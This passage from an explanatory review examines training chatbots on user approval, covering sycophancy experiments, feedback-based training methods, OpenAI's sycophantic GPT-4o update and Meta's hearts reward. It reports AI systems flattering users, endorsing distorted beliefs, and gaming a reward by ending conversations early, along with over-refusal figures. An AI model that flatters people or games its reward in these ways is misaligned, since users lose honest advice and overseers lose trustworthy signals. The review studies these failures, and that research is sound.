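| Belief that they were in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants still rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. A developer who used any of these reactions as a reward signal would reinforce the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

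Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after a critical reply and 50% after a supportive one. Supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them rate it lower but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

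The experiments don't show how people would rate a balanced response, because the replies took one side or the other. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as support. The researchers measured people's intentions after one conversation, not whether anyone apologised or whether apologising helped. The real conflicts were somewhat ambiguous, so some participants may have been right to stand their ground.

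### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

A person may have good reasons for wanting a chatbot to make a decision for them or take their side. Someone writing in a second language may be glad to send Claude's message word for word, and someone whose father has just died may not want a list of things they could have done differently. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the higher ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They don't count deference itself as disempowering, since people often defer sensibly to others, such as doctors.

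Their method can't easily distinguish sensible deference from harmful deference, because Claude applied Anthropic's criteria without knowing what the users valued or how things turned out. The researchers warn that an AI can disempower people by replacing their values with its own, even if its intentions are good. A developer who trains a chatbot to refuse advice that users sincerely want could disempower them in the same way.

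The human standard in Cheng and colleagues' study is also debatable. The forum's verdict reflects one group's views, although the researchers got similar results with online workers' judgements. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues note that the human responses probably reflect American norms, and say they do not aim to define ideal behaviour for a model. A person who cares more about self-respect than reconciliation might reasonably prefer the supportive reply.

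But this argument justifies rewarding approval only if users know what they are choosing. Participants often described the supportive chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If they thought they were getting an impartial opinion, they were not knowingly choosing comfort when they rated it highly. The paternalism objection is much stronger for people who ask for comfort and know they are getting it.

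In many tasks, pleasing users rarely conflicts with helping them. A user who wants a spreadsheet formula to work will usually be pleased when it does. Software development made up about 40% of the Claude conversations and seldom showed potential for disempowerment. The conflict is concentrated in a smaller group of conversations, but Williams and colleagues' experiments suggest that good ratings in other conversations would not protect the users in that group.

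### What people think later

If people still approved of supportive advice months later, there would be much less reason to treat their first reaction as a mistake. There is little direct evidence on whether they do. Liang and colleagues found that ratings became a better reward when raters saw the outcome of a purchase, but the training used simulated outcomes.

Some users returned to the same conversation with Claude and described what had happened. Those who had sent messages that Claude wrote sometimes regretted it at once, saying "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with signs of such actions had a much lower share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. This suggests that ratings can fall once people see the consequences, but the researchers identified many of these cases by expressions of regret, so low ratings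 were to be expected.

By contrast, users who had clearly adopted a distorted belief gave ratings above the baseline. Some had ended relationships or lost money because of such beliefs, and most still held them. If asked again after a month, these people might give another thumbs-up. Delayed ratings are therefore more useful for advice whose results are obvious than for beliefs that change how someone interprets the results.

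Longer trials also suggest that people can value advice that does them little lasting good. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use, and neither found clear long-term benefits for wellbeing. In one, participants readily acted on a chatbot's personal advice, but doing so did not improve their wellbeing. These results do not show harm, and people may reasonably enjoy a conversation that has no lasting effect.

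### Where approval is a good guide

Users' approval is most informative when they know the subject or can quickly test the answer. The votes on scientific literature are encouraging, and in Palod and colleagues' experiment people found the model's reasoning most useful on problems they already knew something about. Approval is a poor guide when people can judge an answer only by how it sounds. It is also a poor guide in personal disputes, where the chatbot is given only one side and the person rating the answer has a strong interest in the verdict.

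Many everyday requests fall between these extremes. Nobody has shown how closely users' approval of a diet plan or a cover letter matches its value to them. A developer could find out by asking a random sample of users to rate an answer immediately and again three months later, and by having experts check the facts.

Before users get personal advice, the developer could ask whether they want comfort, an impartial opinion or a decision made for them. It could then randomly assign them a chatbot that tends to take their side or one that tends to challenge them. If 70% of people approved of one version after three months, detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 1,300 follow-up answers for each version.

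Critics would have much less reason to override the ratings of people who had asked for comfort if those people were still glad of it three months later. But early approval from people who had asked for an impartial opinion would be a bad reward if they liked the supportive chatbot at first and regretted it later. The researchers should also ask the other person in each dispute how things turned out, because a user who wrongly believes they were right may never regret the advice.

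## Do users' follow-up messages teach models anything new?

People who never rate an answer often write back about it. If a user responds to a birthday speech with "she's turning 60, not 50", the message identifies the mistake, whereas a thumbs-down would only show that something was wrong. Such a message is useful for training only if the model could not easily have found the mistake itself and the lesson applies to other people's requests.

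### What a message can carry

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit of information. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, describe how developers lose information when they turn a written comment into a score. A comment that an answer is correct but repetitive and a comment that it is compact but full of typos could both become a reward of 0.8, although they call for different changes. Many comments are mixed or uncertain, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", and any score for them would be arbitrary. Scores also mean different things in different tasks, because praise is easier to earn on a simple sum than on a difficult program.

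Luo and colleagues instead train a model to produce each answer from the request and the comment that the answer received. The developer can then supply a very positive comment with a new request, and the model writes an answer that would earn it. In pilot tests, this method matched or beat strong methods that use scores. It does not remove bias, because if users praise flattery, a model asked for an answer that earns praise will flatter them.

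### How often users give feedback in words

Much of the evidence comes from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from users who shared their logs in exchange for free access. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a paper by researchers at Meta, used GPT-4o to sort these users' messages.

| Kind of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
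| New request | 40.4% |
| Retry with feedback | 26.5% |
| Retry without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Retries with feedback were about 265 times as common as hearts on Meta's chatbot. They made up 83% of messages after the fifth turn, probably because satisfied users had left by then. They averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for first requests.

Estimates of how often follow-ups contain feedback vary a lot with the definition of feedback. *WildReward* used a model to classify 10,000 WildChat follow-ups and counted 17% as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral. Meta reports that retries with feedback make up 36% of follow-ups. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in 30 of the second messages. A user who asks for a shorter version may dislike the first one or may need both, and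 the log often doesn't show which.

### Rewriting answers with the user's complaint

Meta's researchers call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction, or RLHI. In its main form, a model uses the user's complaint to write a better version of its own poor answer. The researchers then train the model to prefer the new version to the original.

They use DPO, the method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. It puts the following score for each answer into the Bradley-Terry formula:

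β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives answer y, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the scale. Training widens the gap between the two scores by making the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. The model also sees a summary of the user's preferences, drawn from their past conversations.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on conversations from 1,268 users. They compared RLHI with a version in which the model wrote a new answer without seeing the complaint or its first attempt. The first column of results in the table shows how often OpenAI's o3 preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's in real conversations. The other two columns are standard tests of general requests.

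| Training | Real conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Fresh answers, no complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

Most of the improvement came without using the content of users' complaints. Using that content added 5.7 percentage points on real conversations and almost nothing on the standard tests. It helped more with matching answers to individual users. When the models could use a summary of each user's preferences, their answers won 62.5% of o3's comparisons on this measure with complaint-based training and 54.6% without it.

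Ten people also compared the RLHI model's answers with the untrained model's, and they preferred the RLHI model's 72.6% of the time. This comparison doesn't separate what the complaints contributed from the effect of the rest of the training.

The method relied heavily on filters to select which user complaints to learn from. It used a conventional reward model to discard rewrites that scored lower than the originals, and a second filter to remove other low-quality examples. Training raised the win rate on real conversations by more than 20 points with these filters, but by only 2.5 points without them.

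The complaints may also have been a poor match for the answers. Users had complained about ChatGPT's answers, but the researchers replaced those with new ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's writing. A better match might have made the complaints more useful.

RLHI also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but this experiment used no real complaints. The researchers took 10,000 incorrect solutions to maths problems in which human annotators had marked the faulty steps. Simulated users then made comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". These comments identified the faulty step without giving the right answer. A student who needs help with the problem often won't know which step is wrong.

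### Learning from hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that needs no rewriting. The model reads the conversation twice, once as it stood when it answered and once with the user's next message added as a guide. The method then compares the probabilities of each token in the original answer:

A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i)]

Here x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message, y_i is a token in the answer and y_<i is the part of the answer before that token. Training reinforces tokens that the message makes more likely (positive A_i) and discourages those it makes less likely (negative A_i).

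In the earlier example about whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet" and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Token | Probability without the reply | With the reply | A_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| comma | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |

The comma gets the largest penalty because the answer should have ended there. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the "YES". The user's reply therefore shows which part to keep and which to change.

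This is called self-distillation, because a copy of the model that can see the user's reply teaches one that can't. JD.com's shopping assistant uses this method. An unrelated reply teaches the model very little. In one example, a user asks for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, and seeing the second request hardly changes the probabilities the model assigns to the email's words.

The paper also gives an idealised proof that the method increases the user's hidden reward. The proof assumes that the model applies Bayes' rule, which favours answers that make the user's reply likely. But people are much more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after a wordy answer, so applying Bayes' rule strictly would reinforce wordiness. The method works in this example because the model is prompted to use the reply as guidance and treats it as a correction. The experiments are therefore better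 evidence for the method than the proof.

The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. The table shows results for two of the models.

| Test | Qwen3-8B before | After | Qwen3-4B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
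| Maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

The only clear decline was in the smaller model's maths and coding. The researchers suggest that weaker models are less able to interpret what users write. The other two models, both from the Olmo family, mostly improved by less than two points.

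When the researchers used randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead, Qwen3-8B's gains shrank and its maths and coding score fell to 13.4. Choosing conversations with clear feedback helps, though the method didn't fail with random ones.

The gains can't have come from imitating the logged answers, because training Qwen3-4B to copy them cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. It is less clear how much the content of the follow-up messages mattered. Shuffling the messages among conversations would be a good test, as shuffling star ratings was for eBay's translations.

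Later results were less encouraging. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on logs with simulated feedback. The method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 49.6 but lowered that of Ministral3-14B, a model from Mistral, from 49.8 to 48.7. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) studied self-distillation more generally and found that it mainly turns models into specialists. Training on maths raised one model's score on a competition test from 33% to 56%, but training on several subjects lowered scores on a set of hard science questions.

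Specialisation may help when the aim is to suit one person. In a simulation, Qwen3-4B learned to write summaries for a user who liked short, casual and beginner-friendly answers. After 50 interactions, its summaries beat the untrained model's over 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. But Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the summaries, so Qwen3-4B may partly have learned the style that Qwen3-8B treats as casual.

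### Turning messages into grades

Rewriting and self-distillation can train a model only on answers that users have already replied to. WildReward instead uses the replies to train a reward model, which can score answers to new requests.

An open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, first sorts each reply into one of five levels: rejection, correction of an error, unclear, engagement or satisfaction. The researchers discard the unclear ones, which leaves about 186,000 examples with grades from 1 to 4. For each answer, the reward model estimates the probability that the grade y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is:

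R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6, the model's expected grade. Training uses the order of the grades without assuming equal steps between them. But the final reward counts each step equally, so moving from rejection to correction raises it as much as moving from engagement to satisfaction.

Open praise is so rare that the researchers also count relevant follow-up questions as engagement, and therefore as mild approval. This is risky because someone who asks what a term in the answer means may be interested, or may have found the answer confusing.

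Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with WildReward raised its average score on six tests from 58.1 to 62.6. Training it with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, raised the score to 60.4. When the wrong answer had the more appealing style, WildReward still picked the right one 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional models. But on RewardBench, an older and more general test, WildReward scored 86.0% and the best conventional model scored 95.1%.

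These results show that users' replies can produce a useful reward model without paid comparisons. But WildReward started from a newer language model than ArmoRM did, which may explain some of its advantage, so the results don't establish that replies are better than paid comparisons.

Reward models did better when the same amount of training data came from ten times as many people. Meta's researchers found the same when they compared 1,268 users with 10 users who had each written much more. This is good evidence that a large user base supplies useful variety that a few annotators can't.

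A few bad labels could also do a lot of damage. The researchers corrected the labels in 572 cases, 0.3% of the data, in which users had complained about a justified refusal. This raised the smaller reward model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on requests that a model should refuse, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests.

### Wishes that apply to one person

A follow-up message can contain information no model could have guessed and still be bad to train on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. This is new information about that user, but the model shouldn't learn to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. The researchers used a model to check whether pieces of real feedback should apply to anyone who asked the same question, and only 47.9% passed. A human annotator agreed with 86% of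 a sample of these verdicts.

Li and colleagues built a training method to address this problem. Their system splits each message into parts and sorts them into three groups. A fix is something every good answer to the request needs, such as a correct date. An optional refinement, such as an analogy with a kitchen, suits some cases. The rest, including unrelated requests, is not reliable evidence about the original answer. When Qwen3-8B sorted messages from real conversations, 19% of the parts were fixes, 43% were refinements and 38% were neither.

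One added component of the model learns the fixes as default behaviour. Another checks whether each finished answer needs refinement. After training on real feedback, Ministral3-14B gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, while its knowledge score barely changed. On new requests from WildChat, its win rate against the original answers rose by only 1.1 points.

Gains were larger with simulated users, whose feedback was much easier to learn from. Li and colleagues had a model check whether feedback was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it pointed to a real problem. Feedback met all four conditions in 97.0% of simulated tasks and 50.4% of real ones. The gap hardly changed after they matched the types of task. Tests with simulated complaints, such as Meta's maths experiment, therefore probably overstate how much a model would learn from the same number of real complaints.

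A model can still learn from personal preferences in general training if many people share them. If most people who ask for an email draft then ask for a shorter one, shorter drafts are a sensible default. But one person's preference is most useful when that person uses the model again.

### Doubts about real feedback

Liu and colleagues are more sceptical of training on real messages. They found that feedback was hard to detect. When GPT-4o-mini read whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback that people had marked, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. The human annotators also differed somewhat, with an agreement score of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback.

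This objection has probably weakened, because GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025. WildReward checked 200 of gpt-oss-120b's labels by hand and found the positive and negative ones mostly accurate. But better detection doesn't help when the user's complaint is unreasonable.

Liu and colleagues found that the requests before praise were slightly more toxic than average. Users tended to praise a model for going along with an inappropriate request, sometimes to encourage it to go further. A developer who simply reinforced praised answers could therefore weaken the model's safety training. The requests that led to praise were also of lower quality than average in logs from Chatbot Arena, but of higher quality in WildChat.

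Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints. For each poor answer, they had GPT-4o-mini write one replacement using the complaint and another using only the original request. GPT-4o-mini was stronger than most of the models that had written the original answers. A reward model compared the two replacements. On the Chatbot Arena logs, it preferred the complaint-based version 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% when it wasn't.

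They also trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 replacements of each kind. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions written by people, while WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers to both.

| Model and source of logs | MT-Bench, fresh answers | MT-Bench, complaint-based | WildBench, fresh answers | WildBench, complaint-based |
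|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Chatbot Arena | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, Chatbot Arena | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on users' complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on the easier test and hurt in all four on the harder one. Using KTO to train only on whether users' replies were positive or negative, and not on what they said, also gave mixed results.

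Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already detailed, so a model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid may follow those requests less closely. This is plausible, since a model trained on the vegan recipe, for example, would learn to add a requirement that wasn't in the request.

These results conflict less with Meta's than they seem to. Meta's model rewrote its own answers, so it could use the complaint to find faults it had just failed to avoid. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model write the replacements, and it could avoid many of the original faults without that help. Meta also filtered out bad rewrites and trained on pairs of better and worse answers, while Liu and colleagues trained only on the replacements. Even so, both studies found that much of the gain a developer might have credited to users came from fresh answers.

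### Fixes that the judge missed

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the complaints lead to improvements that model judges fail to detect. Their main experiment began with good answers to 500 difficult questions. A model then produced 2,000 faulty versions of these answers, each with one of four kinds of error. For example, it might remove the inactivity condition from an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database, so that the instruction would delete every account.

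Gemini 3 Flash, the larger model in the study, and the smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the faulty answers. Sometimes they saw a short complaint explaining how to fix the error, and sometimes only the conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether the error was gone. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations, after removing feedback that seemed to apply to only one user.

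| Model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, inserted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Smaller model, inserted errors | 49% | 81% |
| Larger model, real feedback | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real feedback | 26% | 53% |

The researchers also varied how much detail the complaint gave. For the larger model, an explanation of the fix raised the success rate by about 9 points, a description of the problem by 6, and a bare "Nope" or "Wrong" by 3. For the smaller model, the gains were about 32, 17 and 10 points. A bare "Nope" is much like a thumbs-down, so roughly a third of the benefit of explaining the fix came from the signal that something was wrong, and the rest came from the details in the explanation.

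Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions of each answer without access to the complaint. On the real conversations, it chose the larger model's revision without feedback 55% of the time and the one with feedback 33% of the time, with the rest ties. In 215 of the larger model's cases, the earlier check had found that the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the one without it did not. Gemini chose the fixed answer in only 34% of those cases, compared with 54% of the 274 such cases for the smaller model.

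Judges seem to have trouble recognising corrections they couldn't have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it picked the fixed answer 88% of the time for errors it could fix alone, but 72% for errors it had needed feedback to fix. Revisions without feedback also changed tone and formatting more, which may have attracted the judge.

If this is right, a developer who lets a model judge choose the training examples could throw away corrections that only users can supply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that earlier studies, including Liu and colleagues', may have underrated user feedback for the same reason.

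### How well does the reply hold up?

The evidence from inserted errors is fairly strong, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. People who checked a sample of the fixes also largely agreed with the automatic check (a kappa of 0.81). For the larger model, when only the revision with feedback had removed the error, the judge preferred that revision just 55% of the time, even though an error such as deleting every account matters more than good formatting.

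The results from real conversations are harder to interpret. The check counted a revision as successful if it did what the user asked for in the complaint, and only one of the two revisions was written using the complaint, so that one was almost certain to have some advantage. The judge that compared the revisions hadn't seen the complaint, so it might reasonably have preferred an answer that suited the original request better. The researchers tried to remove purely personal wishes, but even in a generally useful complaint, the user can be asking for one of several good answers.

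The check also agreed poorly with people on real data, with a kappa of 0.24. Kappa compares actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is how often the check and a person agree, and c is how often they would agree by chance. If both marked 80% of revisions as successful, they would agree by chance 68% of the time, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they actually agreed about 76% of the time. The kappa of 0.24 comes from only 63 examples, so it is uncertain.

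As with randomly flipped votes, random mistakes by the check would make the difference between the two kinds of revision look smaller. But if the check credited answers for repeating the complaint's words, it would exaggerate the benefit of feedback. A low kappa doesn't show which kind of mistake was more common.

The check's mistakes matter even more for the claim that the judge preferred unfixed answers 63% of the time for the larger model. The researchers selected those cases because the check had passed one revision and failed the other. With an unreliable check, some of those differences will be mistakes, and the judge may have been right to disagree with it.

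Judge error also doesn't fully explain Liu and colleagues' results. Their reward model scored the complaint-based answer higher only 48% of the time, even when its input included the complaint, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge didn't have. The reward model may still have been a poor judge for other reasons.

The most important gap in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' work is that they did not train a model. They showed, unsurprisingly, that a model can use a complaint to improve its current answer. They expect training on complaints to help too, but a trained model has to answer the next person without seeing a complaint. It might learn to include a safety condition in every database command, or only in commands for one database.

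How much users add also depends on the model. When the feedback came from real users, the larger model fixed 70% of the problems without it, so most of the complaints added little that the model couldn't work out itself. Stronger models will probably work out even more on their own, but they may also make better use of the remaining feedback. Feedback closed 63% of the gap between the larger model's success rate and 100%, compared with 36% for the smaller one. A strong model may therefore benefit more from a few hard complaints than from many easy ones.

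Other reactions, such as where a reader pauses, can also supply information that a model couldn't work out from an answer's text alone. When Chang and colleagues added mouse and gaze data to a reward model and used it to train eight language models, the relative improvement in the models' answers nearly tripled.

### An experiment that could decide

The best test would keep the training the same and vary only the feedback used to write the training examples. A developer could take answers that real users had complained about and have one model rewrite each answer four times: once after seeing the user's message, once knowing only that the user was unhappy, once after seeing a complaint from a model judge that had read the answer, and once with no feedback. The developer would then train four copies of the model, each on one set of rewrites, with equal numbers of examples.

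A model judge might filter out useful corrections, so the developer could run the experiment once with the model judge and once with people checking the rewrites against the complaints.

Randomly chosen users who had not written any of the complaints would then try the four copies on their own requests. One measure would be how often they had to correct the model. If 26.5% of messages are retries with feedback, detecting a 5% relative reduction in that share would take at least 17,400 messages per copy, compared with 6.3 million for hearts.

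Fewer corrections could also mean that users had given up or hadn't noticed a mistake. The developer should ask a random sample of users whether they got what they needed, and have experts check some of the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. A model judge could grade the same answers to show whether it missed improvements that people could see.

If the copy trained on invented complaints did as well as the one trained on real messages, users would have taught the model nothing that a judge couldn't. If a copy told only that the user was unhappy did as well, a thumbs-down would be enough. The developer should also test the copies on new requests from the people who wrote the original complaints. If training on real messages improved answers only for those people, developers should use follow-ups to personalise a chatbot and look elsewhere for lessons that apply to everyone.

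## What happened when chatbots were trained on user approval

OpenAI and Meta have each trained a very widely used chatbot with user approval as part of the reward, and later described what went wrong. OpenAI's case had more serious consequences, but Meta published far more numbers.

### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and OpenAI released five major updates to it over the following year. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model.

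User preferences were already part of this training before April 2025. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which reproduces a Wall Street Journal article, describes a method that staff called LUPO, or "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this data hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

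The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that pass separate tests can still fail together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.10 less than an honest one under the old reward. The thumbs reward adds 0.06 to the flattering answer's score, and another change adds 0.06 more. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores 0.04 higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher.

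*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many candidates for the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from a version known as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

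The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI describes a vaguer warning, saying that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its published rules told models not to flatter people. Managers therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's impressions, and they favored the metrics.

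OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

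### Approval counted twice

OpenAI relied partly on user approval both to train HH and to decide to release it, so the A/B test was not an independent check on the training. Suppose a model that serves users better and one that only flatters them more each have an 80% chance of winning the test. A win then doesn't help the developer tell which kind of model it has.

Choosing the most popular of several candidates is also a mild form of training on approval. If some candidates flatter people more than others, and people like flattery, the winner will probably be one of the more flattering ones.

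It is less clear why users liked HH in the test but complained about it after release. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, compared HH to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that did well in taste tests and then annoyed Coca-Cola's customers. She suggested that people prefer flattery when comparing two answers but tire of it when it is everywhere. Her suggestion fits the side-by-side choices but doesn't explain why test users came back more often.

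Another possibility is that the users who complained were not typical. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and most people may have gone on enjoying the flattery. If so, OpenAI was right to withdraw the update, but a larger A/B test would not have given it a reason to do so.

### What remains unknown about the cause

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no separate test of how much each change contributed to the sycophancy. Training eight versions, one for each combination of three changes (including none), would have shown what each change did alone and with the others. But the update contained more than three changes, and each additional change doubles the number of versions needed.

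Other accounts give slightly different causes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Fortune (2025) reports a hacker's claim that the update's system prompt had told the model to "match the user's vibe". Such an instruction could increase flattery without any training. OpenAI says its Sunday change to the prompt reduced much of the harm, but this doesn't show that the original prompt was the cause, because a new instruction can also suppress behavior that came from training.

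The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, before the update that introduced the thumbs reward. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this included the restored one. OpenAI kept that version to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. The thumbs reward therefore probably increased sycophancy that was already present. LUPO may have helped to cause that earlier sycophancy, but OpenAI has not published evidence that would settle this.

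It is also hard to say how much harm the update did. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. But worrying conversations began before HH and continued for months after OpenAI withdrew it, so HH alone can't explain them. Some of the people might have become ill even without ChatGPT.

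In early 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so even a very large A/B test would have missed such effects. With that measurement in place, ChatGPT had enough users to detect them. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a 25% relative increase in that rate would take about 360,000 users on each version, and ChatGPT had 500 million users a week.

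### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction, which they measured by retention. They tested whether new users' reactions on their first day with Meta's chatbot predicted activity between 8 and 14 days later, controlling for factors such as how many prompts each person had sent.

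A rise of ten percentage points in a user's rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of users normally return, the odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Multiplying by 1.08 gives 0.72, which means 41.9% return.

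A correlation between hearts and return visits is a weak reason to train on hearts. People who already like a chatbot will probably both give it hearts and come back, so persuading someone to leave another heart may not affect whether they return. Meta's most successful version raised hearts from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Even if hearts did cause people to return, by the same calculation that increase would bring back only about one extra user in 20,000.

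Given one message that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the reward model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone and style.

### What the hearts reward changed

The three versions of the chatbot had identical training except for the weight on predicted hearts.

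| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, in which only the gaps between scores matter. If every score were 10 points higher, the fall of 0.25 would be about 2% instead of 16%, with no change in the chatbot. The gaps are easier to interpret when the Bradley-Terry formula converts them to preference rates. Annotators would prefer an answer from the version with the smaller weight to a baseline answer about 48% of the time, and an answer from the version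 with the larger weight about 44% of the time.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Response length changed by no more than 2%, because the team had made sure that length had little effect on the reward model's scores.

The reward model scored farewells highly because users often leave a heart on the chatbot's goodbye after a conversation they have enjoyed. It learned that goodbyes and hearts go together, but not that the hearts were for the earlier conversation. The chatbot could then raise its predicted reward by saying goodbye before the user was ready to leave. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day.

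Meta had chosen hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to return, but training on hearts taught the chatbot to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The word "bye" can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. If messages containing it were still twice as likely as average to get a heart, increasing their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add about 2% to the total, which actually rose by 28%. Other kinds of farewell may have added more, but much of the gain probably came from the warmer tone.

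Refusals had the opposite problem. Users rarely give a refusal a heart, even when it is justified, so the reward model scored some refusals too low. Han and colleagues tried filtering these cases out of the training data, but this made little difference. They left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to protect refusals. The rise in safety violations suggests this worked only partly, although the increase is small and they give no margin of error.

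### Why accurate predictions were not enough

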